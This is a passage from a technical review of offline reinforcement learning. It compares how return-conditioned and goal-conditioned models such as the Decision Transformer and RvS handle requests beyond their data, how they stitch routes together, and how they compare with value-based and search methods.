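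Using estimates also brings back some of the difficulties that return conditioning was meant to avoid. Gao and colleagues moved each episode's entire reward to the last step in four robot datasets, which makes values hard to learn by dynamic programming. Average scores were 88.0 for the Decision Transformer, 81.7 for the advantage-conditioned model, 62.7 for implicit Q-learning and 13.4 for conservative Q-learning. These tasks are deterministic, so the recorded return was already an accurate label. ESPER avoids much of this difficulty because, without chance, its ideal solution puts each trajectory in its own cluster and reduces to ordinary return conditioning. Paster and colleagues found that ESPER performed about as well as the Decision Transformer overall in nine standard robot tests.

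Better labels can't correct for information that the recorded agent had and the model lacks. The guarantee for Dichotomy of Control assumes that each reward and next state follows a given history and action as often in the data as in the environment. The prize-or-frog puzzle breaks this assumption. Every recorded choice of a box won the prize, so the average return, the advantage and the worst case would all make both boxes look like certain wins.

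## Experiments asking for returns higher than any in the data

A trained network outputs an action for any requested return, including returns far above the best in its data, but the theory doesn't determine what that action will be. Researchers find out by running a *sweep*, in which they train one model, request a range of returns, run many episodes at each setting, and compare the achieved return with the requested one. The two are equal if the model does exactly what the user asks. When the requested return exceeds the best in the data, the achieved return might keep rising, level off or fall.

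### Did the Decision Transformer beat its data?

Chen and colleagues varied the return they requested from the Decision Transformer on Atari games and simulated robots. Requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task, and nearly equal on Pong and on two of the robots, HalfCheetah and Walker. On Seaquest, the model could earn more than the best episode in its data, and they concluded that it can sometimes extrapolate.

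Their main Atari results make this conclusion doubtful. They requested roughly the best return in the data for Breakout and Pong, and about five times the best return for Qbert and Seaquest. The table gives scores in game points, averaged over three training runs. Plain cloning uses the same network without a return as input.

| Game | Requested return | Best return in the data (approximate) | Decision Transformer | Plain cloning |
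|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 90 | 90 | 77 | 41 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 17 | 10 |
| Qbert | 2,500 | 500 | 2,216 | 2,464 |
| Seaquest | 1,450 | 290 | 1,129 | 969 |

The request helped most on Breakout and Pong, where the requested return was about equal to the best recorded return. On Seaquest the gain over cloning was small. On Qbert the Decision Transformer did slightly worse than cloning (15.4 against 17.3 on the scale where a professional player scores 100). The Qbert scores varied so much between runs, though, that this difference means little.

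Plain cloning, which receives no request, also beat the best recorded return, by a factor of more than three on Seaquest and almost five on Qbert. Chen and colleagues don't explain this, but the scores and the recorded returns may be on different scales. Atari researchers often clip each reward to at most 1 point for training, which can make the returns in a dataset much lower than the game's own scores. If that happened here, a score above 290 on Seaquest would not be extrapolation. The fairer measure of what the request added on Seaquest is the gap between 1,129 with it and 969 without it.

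A model can outperform its training data for reasons other than the return it was asked for. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on transcripts of chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in the dataset. They credit low-temperature sampling, which makes the model choose its most probable move more often than the players did. Suppose players find the right move 60% of the time and make one particular blunder the other 40%. A temperature of 0.1 raises both probabilities to the tenth power before rescaling them, so the model plays the right move 98% of the time. This improvement doesn't require asking for a stronger player. A sweep of requested returns therefore shows that a model extrapolates from its request only if the achieved return keeps rising as the request goes further past the data.

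### Requests between the recorded returns

Interpolation can also fail, although it should be easier than extrapolation. The standard robot datasets come in several grades, with scores on a scale where an expert gets 100. The *medium* data come from a policy that scores about a third as high as an expert. The *medium-replay* data contain everything an agent recorded while training to that level, and the *medium-expert* data mix the medium policy's episodes with an equal number of steps from an expert.

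Emmons and colleagues varied the requested return for their small RvS network on Walker's medium-expert data. The network could reach only two levels of performance, which matched the two policies in the data. A request for 100 earned about 70, and one for 110 earned about 105. The network had learned two behaviours, and the request selected between them. Emmons and colleagues conclude that it was in effect imitating a subset of the demonstrations. Results from Chen and colleagues fit this view. Across eight robot datasets, the Decision Transformer averaged 56.1, and a network that cloned the best 10% of the data averaged 56.7.

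Asking for a return of 110 worked much better than asking for 100, which a user could not have guessed. Emmons and colleagues tuned the target return for each task, choosing 110 for the medium-expert data, 90 or 60 for most of the lower-quality Hopper and Walker data, and 40 for the lower-quality HalfCheetah data. They call choosing the target without trial runs an important open problem.

Tuning could not make up for poor data. Emmons and colleagues asked RvS for a return of 40 on data from random behaviour. It scored 3.9 on HalfCheetah, 7.7 on Hopper and −0.2 on Walker, while plain cloning scored 2.3, 4.8 and 1.7. With the same request on HalfCheetah's medium data, RvS scored 41.6, but plain cloning scored 42.6 without a request.

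Researchers disagree about how well the Decision Transformer follows requests on HalfCheetah. Chen and colleagues found that achieved returns matched requested returns almost perfectly. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) reports sweeps of several versions of the model, all with a large gap between the two, and on HalfCheetah changing the request made almost no difference. The data may explain part of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues ran their robot sweeps on medium-replay data, which include policies from every stage of training, so an episode's return is closely related to how the agent was acting. That relationship is much weaker when one policy generated all the data. Chen and colleagues' own settings also suggest that the match did not hold everywhere, since they list a request of half the expert's score for HalfCheetah, yet the model trained on medium-expert data scored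 86.8 on a scale where the expert scores 100.

### Requests beyond the best recorded return

*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) is the most detailed study of high requests. It varied the return requested from RvS and the Decision Transformer on the three grades of Walker data. RvS still performed well at very high requests on the medium and medium-expert data. On the medium-replay data, where most episodes have low returns, its performance rose with the request until about the best recorded return and then fell sharply. The Decision Transformer's performance stayed level as the request rose on all three.

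The HalfCheetah results show how far scores can fall when performance collapses. The table combines the tuned RvS scores and the cloning scores from Emmons and colleagues with the scores Nguyen and colleagues measured when they requested an expert's return.

| HalfCheetah data | RvS, request of 40 | RvS, request for expert's return | Decision Transformer, request for expert's return | Plain cloning |
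|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 41.6 | 16.2 | 42.5 | 42.6 |
| Medium-replay | 38.0 | −0.4 | 34.5 | 36.6 |

With the higher request, RvS lost more than half its score on the medium data and all of it on the medium-replay data. The gap between the requested return and the returns in the data probably matters, as well as the quality of the data. An expert's return is more than twice the returns in the medium data, even though those data are not a mix of poor episodes.

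RvS conditions on the average reward needed over the remaining steps, so a request that starts moderately outside the data can move very far outside it during an episode. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the best recorded behaviour earns 3 points per step. A request for 5,000 points starts as 5 points per step. If the model earns 3 per step, it still needs 2,300 points after 900 steps, so the input has risen to 23 points per step. The Decision Transformer has a similar problem, since its return-to-go would be 2,300 at a point where the best recorded episodes had 300 left to earn.

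Requesting a return can also hurt performance on tasks that plain cloning handles well. In a simulated kitchen, a robot arm has to complete several jobs, such as opening a microwave and flipping a switch. Emmons and colleagues requested a return of 110, the best setting they found. RvS averaged 1.0, compared with 51.5 for plain cloning.

### Why a flat curve means the request has no effect

The Decision Transformer's level performance, which Nguyen and colleagues call reliable, suggests that the request no longer influences what the model does. A model that adjusted its actions to meet the request would behave differently when asked for twice the best recorded return than when asked for the best return itself. The HalfCheetah scores support this reading, because the Decision Transformer scored about as much when asked for an expert's return as plain cloning did with no request.

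Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the architecture makes this possible. The Decision Transformer receives the return and the state as separate items in a sequence, and its attention layers compute a weight for each, so it can predict actions well from recent states while giving the return little weight. RvS feeds both into an ordinary feedforward network as a single input, so an unfamiliar return disturbs the whole calculation.

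They tested this by building a version of the transformer that merges the return and state at each step into one token, so that attention can't skip the return. The achieved return then depended strongly on the requested return, but this didn't help the model extrapolate, and performance fell quickly once the request went outside the data. The merged model resembled RvS, though it was still a transformer.

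The experiment doesn't show exactly how the ordinary version loses the request. The Decision Transformer multiplies the return by learned weights to get a vector, then normalises the vector to a standard size. As the return becomes very large, the normalised vector barely changes, so the network might be unable to distinguish a request for twice the best return from one for ten times the best. If the merged version normalises its combined vector in the same way, a very large return would make the state's contribution negligible, which could also explain that version's collapse.

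### Making the request matter less, or more

Nguyen and colleagues propose a remedy with two parts. The first changes how often the model trains on each episode. It sorts the episodes into 20 bins by return and picks bin *b* with probability

$$P(b) \;\propto\; \frac{f_b}{f_b+\lambda}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{r^\star-\bar r_b}{\kappa}\right),$$

where $f_b$ is the share of episodes in the bin, $\bar r_b$ is their average return and $r^\star$ is the best return in the data. The exponential favours bins with high returns. The fraction stops the model from training mostly on a handful of exceptional episodes. With their setting of $\lambda = 0.01$, it is about 0.91 for a bin with a tenth of the episodes and 0.09 for a bin with a thousandth of them.

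The second part, applied to RvS, trains the network on artificially high requests. It takes the best 5% of episodes and adds a random amount to their returns-to-go, enough to raise the starting request to at least the best return in the data. The network is trained to predict the original actions from these raised requests, so it learns to respond to unfamiliar high requests by acting as in the best episodes.

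When the models were asked for an expert's return on nine robot datasets, the remedy raised the average score of RvS from 64.6 to 76.5 (18%). The new weighting alone raised the Decision Transformer's average from 66.7 to 71.9 (8%). More than 60% of the total gain for RvS came from the two HalfCheetah datasets in the table above, so much of the improvement was due to avoiding a collapse. On those datasets, RvS with the remedy scored 42.2 and 40.4, about the same as it had with the tuned request.

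A simpler fix would be to cap every request at the best return in the data. Nguyen and colleagues tested several fixed rules for setting the request and found that none was best everywhere. RvS did best on Walker's medium data when asked for 80% of the best return, but on the other two grades of Walker data it did best when asked for the full return. They also object that a cap rules out extrapolation, whereas their method only discourages it.

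Their evidence that extrapolation survives is that the remedied RvS, they report, earned much more than the best recorded return on Qbert and Seaquest. They requested the same returns as Chen and colleagues, about five times the best return. Unmodified RvS scored −0.4 on Qbert and 0.2 on Seaquest, on the professional scale, and the remedy raised these scores to 19.1 and 1.4. But plain cloning scored 17.3 and 2.1, so the remedied model was only slightly ahead on Qbert and was behind on Seaquest. It would be surprising for a network trained to copy its best episodes to earn several times their return, which is another reason to doubt the stated maximum for these games.

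*Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) observes that the Decision Transformer does not match the returns that users request, and aims to minimise the average absolute difference between requested and achieved returns with a single model. This is useful for someone who wants a moderate result, such as a game opponent of a particular strength. If the requested return is higher than any policy can achieve, the closest match is the highest return the model can earn.

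*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* proposes adding a critic that estimates the value of each action. During training, an extra term encourages the model to choose actions the critic rates more highly when the requested return is higher. When the requested return is higher than any in the data, the result depends on whether the critic's estimates are accurate for actions that the data rarely or never contain.

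### Rare high returns and new routes

In tests on benchmark data it is hard to tell why a high request fails. Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a simpler test with a point that moves around a plane. The data came from 100 random walks of 400 steps that tended to drift towards the top right, and the goal was a region in the centre. They kept the movements the same and changed only the rewards:

- The *dense* reward is 1 inside the goal and decreases gradually with distance from it.
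- The *sparse* reward is 1 inside the goal and 0 everywhere else.
- The *ring of fire* reward is 1 inside the goal, −1 in a ring around it, and 0 elsewhere.

The ring covers more area than the goal, so a random walk that reaches the goal usually loses more points in the ring than it gains in the goal. Few episodes, if any, end with a positive return. With this reward, neither RvS nor the Decision Transformer got a positive return. Both also did poorly with the sparse reward, though less so. With the dense reward they did well, but implicit Q-learning did better.

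A bad choice of request is unlikely to explain the failures. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried RvS with 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 times the best recorded return and the Decision Transformer with six requests between 0 and 300, and reported the best result for each. The dense reward probably helped because even a poor episode's return then gives some indication of whether the agent was moving towards the goal, so the network can learn from low-return episodes how to respond to a higher request. With the ring of fire, however, an agent that approached the goal often got a lower return than one that stayed away.

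They then tested stitching with the sparse reward and a wall that limited the routes to the goal. In the easy dataset, some episodes go up from the starting area, and others begin on the left and go to the goal. RvS did almost as well as dynamic programming. The Decision Transformer failed completely, because its history showed that the episode had begun in the starting area, and every such episode in the dataset went up.

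The hard dataset adds a third group of episodes that go right from the starting area, which makes going right the most common first action. RvS failed on this dataset too. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that the request had never guided the first half of the route in the easy dataset. Given an unfamiliar request, RvS had copied the usual behaviour, which happened to lead to a place where the data showed how to reach the goal. TD3+BC, a dynamic programming method that penalises departures from the recorded actions, struggled on the hard dataset as well.

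Chen and colleagues report a case where stitching did work. They trained a transformer on 1,000 random walks of 10 steps through a network of 20 points, with the return equal to minus the number of steps needed to reach a goal. Its routes were close to the shortest possible, and 15.8% of them were new combinations of recorded segments. At each point, the model estimated how likely each return was, and the procedure weighted these estimates strongly toward short routes and picked a return, so the user did not have to choose one. The requested return could therefore improve in the middle of a route, when it reached a point from which some recorded walk had gone quickly to the goal. The usual procedure, which only subtracts the rewards already received, does not allow this.

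AntMaze is a harder benchmark, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze to a goal. Reaching the goal gives a return of 1 and failing gives 0. In the larger mazes, few recorded episodes succeed, and a good route may have to combine parts of several. Emmons and colleagues measured these success rates, in per cent:

| Maze and dataset | RvS, conditioned on return | Decision Transformer | Cloning only the successes | Plain cloning |
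|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 64.4 | 65.6 | 60.0 | 54.6 |
| Small, diverse | 70.1 | 51.2 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
| Medium, play | 4.5 | 1.0 | 42.1 | 0.0 |
| Medium, diverse | 7.7 | 0.6 | 37.2 | 0.0 |
| Large, play | 3.5 | 0.0 | 28.0 | 0.0 |
| Large, diverse | 3.7 | 0.2 | 34.3 | 0.0 |

In the medium and large mazes, the conditioned models almost always failed, although cloning the successful episodes worked between 28% and 42% of the time. A perfectly trained model asked for success would imitate the successful episodes, so it should do about as well as cloning them. The likely cause of the gap is poor coverage of successful episodes.

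The remedy of Nguyen and colleagues supports this explanation. Training RvS more often on the successful episodes raised its success rate from 0% to 26% on the medium "play" data and from 1% to 24% on the medium "diverse" data. The artificially high requests made little difference, as expected when the only possible returns are 0 and 1. RvS also did far better when given the goal's location instead of a return.

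The comparison with dynamic programming is not entirely clear. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that implicit Q-learning and TD3+BC beat the conditioned models on most of their benchmark datasets, most clearly on AntMaze. But when Emmons and colleagues ran conservative Q-learning themselves, it never reached the goal on any of the four medium and large maze datasets. Its published success rates, from an older version of the data, were between 15% and 61%.

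Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that the return-conditioned Decision Transformer beat dynamic programming methods on a task in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen, when the data contained only 25 human demonstrations. Dynamic programming caught up when the data contained 5,000 expert episodes. The human demonstrations were already good, so the model didn't have to go far beyond them when asked for a high return.

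### Unseen actions and long episodes

In *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) test a case where the best return is missing from the data because nobody took the best action. The environment has a single state, an action is a number $a$, and the reward is $1 - a^2$, so the best action is 0, with a reward of 1. The training data include only actions further than 0.5 from zero, so every recorded reward is below 0.75.

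The Decision Transformer had only a limited ability to exceed these rewards, and replacing the user's requested return with a predicted one didn't fix this. Methods that used a critic chose the better, unseen actions. One of them, the remedy Lin and colleagues propose, starts with the Decision Transformer's action and adjusts it in small steps towards actions the critic rates more highly.

The test favours the critic in one way. The missing actions, from −0.5 to 0.5, lie between recorded ones, so a critic that fits a smooth curve through the data only has to interpolate to find the peak. The conditioned model has to extrapolate, because it takes the reward as its input and the missing rewards are higher than any recorded. If the data contained only actions above 0.5, the critic would have to extrapolate too.

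*Diffusion World Model* (2024) gives the requested return to a diffusion model instead of the policy. The model takes the current state, an action and this return, and predicts a whole sequence of future states and rewards. A value-based method then uses these predictions to help train a policy. An unfamiliar return therefore can't distort the policy's actions directly, but it could do so indirectly by making the predicted futures unrealistically good and inflating the value estimates.

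In long episodes, the rest of the input can become unfamiliar as well, because a Decision Transformer reads its own recent history and its behaviour may depart from the data. *Trust Guided Decision Transformer* (Gautam, Bharadwaj et al., 2026) measured this drift with a separate network trained on the recorded data to predict the next state. While a Decision Transformer steered a point through a medium-sized maze, the network's prediction error rose above its normal range and stayed there for long stretches. If the model fell short of the requested return, the returns-to-go in its history would also stay higher than any in the data, which would add to the drift.

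Their remedy runs the model on its last 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps of history. It discards any length whose recent prediction errors exceed a threshold set from recorded data, and a critic then chooses among the actions from the remaining lengths. In the medium maze, the longest stretch of abnormal error was about one-eighth as long as when the critic chose among all four lengths. The complete method scored 66.1 there, against 8.2 for an ordinary Decision Transformer, but most of that difference comes from other changes. When Gautam and colleagues added the parts of their training method separately, guidance from a critic gave the largest gain.

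## Experiments asking for unseen goals and routes

Very different behaviours can earn the same return. In AntMaze, every failed episode has a return of 0, whether the robot fell over at the start or stopped just short of the goal. A goal state, such as a location in the maze, is more informative. An episode that ended in a dead end still shows how to reach that dead end and every place on the way. Nearby locations also tend to require similar actions, so a network that has learned to reach two points has a good chance of reaching one between them. Similar returns, however, can come from behaviours that have little in common.

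A request for a goal can be new in different ways. Suppose a delivery firm trains a model on its couriers' trips. A street that no courier has visited is an *unseen goal*. If one courier always worked north of the river and another always worked south of it, a trip from north to south is an *unseen pairing*, because the records contain both ends but never in the same trip. If no recorded trip took more than ten minutes, an hour's drive is a *longer route* than any in the data. A model might find a new street by treating it like the streets around it, but to cross the river, it has to join one courier's trip to the bridge with the other's trip from it.

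### Asking for a place instead of a score

Emmons and colleagues trained the same small RvS network on the same AntMaze data, conditioning it on either the goal's location or a return. On the medium "play" data, the goal-conditioned version reached the goal 58.1% of the time and the return-conditioned version 4.5%. The gap was about as large on the medium "diverse" data (67.3% against 7.7%). On the two large-maze datasets, the goal-conditioned version succeeded about a third of the time and the return-conditioned version almost never. In the small mazes, where successful episodes are common, the goal-conditioned version had no consistent advantage.

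The difference must come from the label, since nothing else changed. Only the rare successful episodes carry a return of 1, whereas any episode that passes near the goal carries a useful location. Emmons and colleagues guess that the spatial information in a goal helps the network generalise. But cloning only the successful episodes, without conditioning on a goal or return, worked 42.1% of the time on the medium "play" data, so most of the gap reflects how badly return conditioning did. Goal conditioning also has an advantage because the user has to know that the reward depends on reaching that location.

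Results in the simulated kitchen were similar. Requesting a state in which every job is complete scored 54.0 on average, far above the 1.0 for requesting a return but only slightly above plain cloning's 51.5. In one kitchen dataset, no episode completes all the jobs in sequence. Requesting the goal scored 60.3 there and plain cloning scored 51.5, so at most a small part of the success came from the request.

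Emmons and colleagues also compared RvS with goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), as Ghosh and colleagues ran it, on five tasks with randomly drawn goals. RvS trained only on random behaviour, while GCSL collected its own data as it improved. RvS averaged 62.0 and GCSL 58.0, but GCSL scored higher on four of the five tasks. RvS had the higher average only because it scored 95.8 on a door-opening task, where GCSL scored 28.0. Without that task, RvS averages 53.6 and GCSL 65.5. The scores show that a network can learn many goals from poor data, but not that it can reach unseen ones, because they don't separate goals that random behaviour had reached from goals it hadn't.

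### Goals outside the recorded region

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one that wrote Dichotomy of Control, tested unseen goals in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* In their first task, a point moves around a plane in short steps. The training goals lay mostly on the upper half of a circle of radius 10, and the test goals lay all around that circle and another of radius 20. Moving straight towards the goal is always right, so a network that learned this rule could reach any goal. Plain cloning learned it from clean expert data, but with noisy data it fitted the noise and failed on the new goals. With conservative Q-learning, which deliberately keeps value estimates low, the point stayed in the upper half when the training data was clean expert data.

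They then built a benchmark of 26 tasks in which a simulated arm or hand reaches, pushes, slides or lifts. Nine tasks stay inside the region the data cover. The other 17 move the goal, the object's starting position or both outside it. For example, the recorded pushes might all be on the right side of the table, while the test requires a push to the left side.

| Method | Success inside the recorded region (%) | Success outside it (%) |
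|---|---|---|
| Cloning with the original goals | 59.5 | 21.7 |
| Goal-conditioned supervised learning | 62.3 | 28.8 |
| Conservative Q-learning with relabelled goals | 68.7 | 46.5 |
| Weighted goal-conditioned supervised learning | 88.1 | 62.1 |
| GOAT, the method that Yang and colleagues propose | 90.3 | 67.9 |

Goal-conditioned supervised learning lost more than half its success rate outside the recorded region, even on the easiest task, which was moving the arm's tip to a point. It reached 93.6% of points on the recorded right side and 36.3% on the left, although the same rule works on both sides. GOAT reached 99.0% on the left.

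GOAT still imitates recorded actions towards relabelled goals, but gives more weight to actions with a high advantage, which it estimates with value networks. Yang and colleagues added its parts to plain cloning one at a time. Relabelling raised success outside the recorded region from 21.7% to 28.8%, and weighting by advantage raised it to 53.1%. Several further changes together brought it to 67.9%. The largest gain therefore came from value learning, even though GOAT uses the values only to weight examples. This fits the result with the moving point. Once the weights have suppressed the low-advantage actions, the remaining examples mostly head straight for the goal, and that rule probably extends to new places more easily than a noisy one.

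Yang and colleagues conclude that weighted imitation generalises better than methods that learn cautious value estimates. Their table supports this for imitation with advantage weights, but unweighted imitation did considerably worse than conservative Q-learning on the new tasks.

Theory gives little guidance on how far such generalisation can go. Štrupl and colleagues leave neural-network approximation out of their convergence results. Yang and colleagues prove a bound on the loss for new goals that includes a term for the difference between the training and test distributions. When no test goal occurs in training, that term takes its largest possible value, and the bound exceeds the worst loss any policy could have. The proof also supports weighting the training examples to cover starts and goals evenly, which can increase the influence of rare goals but can't add missing ones.

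### Starts and goals from different records

Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) found in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* that most of the starts and goals tested in the standard maze datasets, including AntMaze, already occur together in the training data. The high scores for goal-conditioned RvS are therefore poor evidence of stitching, which these datasets were designed to test.

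They define the problem with two operators whose paths cross at a junction, one walking from south to north and the other from west to east. The records never pair a southern start with an eastern goal, however much data the operators generate. A policy that copied the average behaviour at each state, with no goal, would still turn east at the junction half the time. As in the stitching counterexample of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the data contain every step needed to go from south to east, but training on pairs from the same trajectory gives no guarantee about the whole trip.

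To test for this, Ghugare and colleagues collected new data in the same mazes. Each data-collecting policy stayed in its own region, and the regions overlapped only slightly. The policies also started and finished at random places, because in the original data a robot's location largely determined its direction, so a network could succeed without using the goal. The researchers tested the networks on goals in a different region from the start. RvS and a goal-conditioned Decision Transformer both struggled. Increasing the data tenfold to 10 million steps barely improved the Decision Transformer in the point mazes, and adding layers had no effect.

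The few successes had little to do with combining routes. Ghugare and colleagues trained ten Decision Transformers, which differed only in their random starting weights, on a five-state environment with one unseen pairing. The three that succeeded had learned to take the same action at the starting state whatever the goal, and that action happened to be correct. The seven that failed had learned to take the action that usually went with the requested goal, whatever the state. When the researchers changed the data so that the right first action depended on the goal, all ten failed. In a slightly larger environment, all ten succeeded by ignoring the goal, and none succeeded once ignoring it no longer worked. RvS had succeeded in much the same way in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' easy maze.

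Ghugare and colleagues create the missing pairings before training. In the courier example, their method takes a recorded trip from the north side to the bridge, finds another trip that passes near the bridge, and picks a later point on that second trip, such as a square in the south. It then trains the network on the first courier's action as an example of a good way to reach the square. The method groups nearby states by clustering and swaps the goal in this way for half of the training examples.

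The remedy improved RvS on five of the six maze tasks and also helped in image-based versions. Across ten environments, the gains reached a factor of 2.5. The remedy also helped in a test that used returns. Two operators had each collected one of two keys, and the model had to collect both when asked for a return of 2, which neither operator had earned.

The method composes routes in the data, and the network then learns the composed pairs in the ordinary way. This requires a reliable measure of which states are close. Two points on opposite sides of a thin wall are close in a straight line, but joining trips there would teach the network a route that doesn't exist. Ghugare and colleagues name the distance measure as the main limitation, though simple straight-line distance worked surprisingly well even between images. They prove that one swap approximates routes with a single join, provided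 nearby states are about equally easy to reach.

### Routes longer than any record

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reaching goals from fixed datasets, tests methods on routes that require joining many recorded trips. Each trip in its "stitch" datasets covers at most four maze cells, and the longest test routes require up to eight trips. The table gives the percentage of test goals that each method reached, averaged over eight training runs.

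Cloning here is goal-conditioned supervised learning on the fixed dataset. Contrastive RL learns how likely the recorded behaviour was to reach each goal after each action, and improves on that behaviour once. GCIVL estimates the best achievable value by a form of dynamic programming. HIQL uses the same kind of value function, but one part of its policy picks a nearby subgoal and another picks actions to reach it. Quasimetric RL learns a distance between states that is never longer than the route through a third state.

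| Maze | Cloning | Contrastive RL | GCIVL | HIQL | Quasimetric RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, medium | 23 | 0 | 70 | 74 | 80 |
| Point, large | 7 | 0 | 12 | 13 | 84 |
| Point, giant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Ant, medium | 45 | 53 | 44 | 94 | 59 |
| Ant, large | 3 | 11 | 18 | 67 | 18 |
| Ant, giant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Cloning reached a fair share of the goals in the medium mazes and almost none in the larger ones. In the medium ant maze, it scored 45% with the short trips and 29% with the standard data, which consist of long trips. The long trips wander between random goals, so they often record a detour between two states, while the short trips are direct. The medium result is therefore not evidence that cloning can stitch well.

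Value learning is also not enough by itself. GCIVL did no better than cloning in the medium ant maze. HIQL more than doubled that score with the same kind of value function, so much of its advantage probably comes from aiming for a nearby subgoal, which keeps each target within the range of the recorded trips.

The benchmark also shows that conditioning on goals doesn't remove the problem of luck. One maze contains holes that send the agent to one of three exits at random, and one exit is a dead end. On the standard data for the point version, quasimetric RL's success rate fell from 86% in an ordinary maze of the same size to 4% in this one, while cloning's fell from 29% to 25%. Park and colleagues attribute quasimetric RL's drop to optimism about lucky outcomes.

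Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, ask when success on short routes carries over to long ones. Their answer relies on the constraint behind quasimetric RL, the triangle inequality

$$d(s,g) \le d(s,w) + d(w,g),$$

where *d* is the number of steps, or a similar measure, from one state to another. Take a policy that always picks the action that most reduces this distance, and suppose that it is optimal for every pair of states closer than *c*. For a goal up to twice as far away, some waypoint *w* on the best route lies within *c*. The inequality makes it possible for the policy to choose the same action for the goal as for the waypoint, and that action is already optimal. Repeating the argument covers distances of 4*c*, 8*c* and so on. Myers and colleagues call the matching of actions *planning invariance*, because breaking the route into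 steps would gain nothing. They also construct policies without this property that are optimal up to some distance and fail one step beyond it. Ordinary goal-conditioned cloning has nothing built in that ties its response to a far goal to its response to a waypoint.

In practice some success is lost with each doubling of the distance. Myers and colleagues measure this with $\eta$, the fraction of the success rate that remains when the goal is twice as far away. In a simple navigation task with short training trips, networks that used ordinary straight-line distance between learned representations had an $\eta$ of about 0.5, and one with a built-in triangle inequality had about 0.8. At eight times the training distance, a policy that started at 100% would succeed about 13% of the time in the first case and 51% in the second. (They describe any policy with an $\eta$ of at least 0.5 as having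 infinite "reach". This is a sum over all distances, and success at any one distance can still be very low.)

They then trained a simulated ant, with eight joints and 27 sensor readings, on goals at most 10 metres away and tested it on more distant ones. Both the training method and the form of the distance network affected performance, and no method generalised perfectly. In a winding maze and with a humanoid robot, the network with the triangle inequality again retained more of its success on distant goals, in tests up to 50 metres. These learners choose actions by comparing estimated distances or values, so the results don't carry over directly to cloning. The theorem also assumes that the policy can already make every short trip from every state, so it covers longer routes through familiar places but not routes into unrecorded regions.

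### Does stitching require dynamic programming?

Dynamic programming can in principle stitch together any two trajectories that share a state, but outside small environments trajectories rarely share exactly the same state. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) argues that stitching then depends on the network treating similar states alike, and that a large enough network might do this without dynamic programming.

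The experiments tested the idea in a grid where an agent picks up boxes and puts them on targets. One group of learners used dynamic programming, and the other used *Monte Carlo* estimates, which base the value of an action on what eventually happened in the recorded attempt. Both groups trained a critic on 500 million steps of their own experience and favoured actions that the critic rated highly.

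In the first test, the agent trains on moving boxes from one quarter of a 6-by-6 grid to a neighbouring quarter. It must then move them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which it could do in two familiar stages through a shared waypoint. With one box, deep Q-learning, which uses dynamic programming, was nearly perfect, while both Monte Carlo learners did far worse on the test than in training. Deep Q-learning also got worse as the number of boxes grew, and with four boxes it never succeeded. Agents often failed by carrying one box diagonally too early, which left the boxes spread across the grid in an arrangement that never occurred in training.

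The second test uses three boxes on a 5-by-5 grid. During training, one box is already on its target, so the agent moves only two, but in the test it must move all three. Every arrangement of boxes in the test also occurs in training. All the learners generalised well here except a Monte Carlo version of Q-learning, which Bortkiewicz and colleagues think explored too little. Contrastive RL, a Monte Carlo method, also did well when trained on three boxes and tested on four. Moving the last box is much like moving the others, so this success could come from similarity between tasks as easily as from joining routes.

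A much larger critic narrowed the gap between training and test for both kinds of learner. Bortkiewicz and colleagues conclude that network size matters more for stitching than the choice between dynamic programming and Monte Carlo estimates. But they compared sizes only on the second test, where most of the learners were already doing well, and not on the test that the Monte Carlo learners failed with a single box.

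OGBench gives more support to dynamic programming. In the large ant maze with camera images as input, contrastive RL beat HIQL 84% to 53% on long recorded trips but lost 11% to 28% on short ones. Park and colleagues conclude that methods that estimate the best achievable value stitch better than methods that estimate the value of the recorded behaviour.

The evidence that better representations help is also mixed. Using the triangle inequality helped in the experiments of Myers and colleagues and in OGBench's point mazes, but on the box tasks a network with the inequality built in learned more slowly and succeeded less often than contrastive RL. Bortkiewicz and colleagues suspect that the constraint adds nothing when every trip takes equally long in both directions.

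Larger critics helped, but Ghugare and colleagues found that making a Decision Transformer deeper did not. These results need not conflict, because the experiments enlarged different kinds of model. A critic estimates how well each action serves the goal, so a roughly correct estimate for a new pairing can still rank the actions correctly. The Decision Transformer has to produce the action itself, and several wrong rules fitted its training data as well as the right one. The box learners could also correct themselves by acting, while the Decision Transformer learned from a fixed dataset. None of these experiments tests a much larger cloning model on data where every shortcut that ignores the start or the goal fails.

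## Conditioning compared with search

A conditioned model can fail because its training trajectories lack the necessary information or because it uses them poorly. Training a search-based system on the same trajectories helps show which is the cause. Several such systems learn from trajectories much as a Decision Transformer does, but use their predictions to compare or improve plans before acting.

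### Beam search with the Trajectory Transformer

The Trajectory Transformer, from Janner, Li and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, appeared at about the same time as the Decision Transformer. Where the Decision Transformer learns to predict only the actions in a sequence, the Trajectory Transformer learns to predict every item, including the states and rewards. The user doesn't request a return, because the planner looks for the highest return it can find:

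1. The model reads the current state and a few recent steps.
2. It samples possible actions from those the data make fairly likely. For each one, it predicts the reward, the return-to-go and the most probable next state.
3. The planner scores each partial plan by adding up the predicted rewards and the return-to-go predicted at its last step. It keeps the best 256.
4. The model extends these plans by another step, and the planner scores them again, until they are 15 steps long.
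5. The agent takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result and starts again.

Keeping a limited number of partial plans in this way is called *beam search*. Language models use it to find probable sentences. The main change here is that the planner ranks plans by reward instead of probability.

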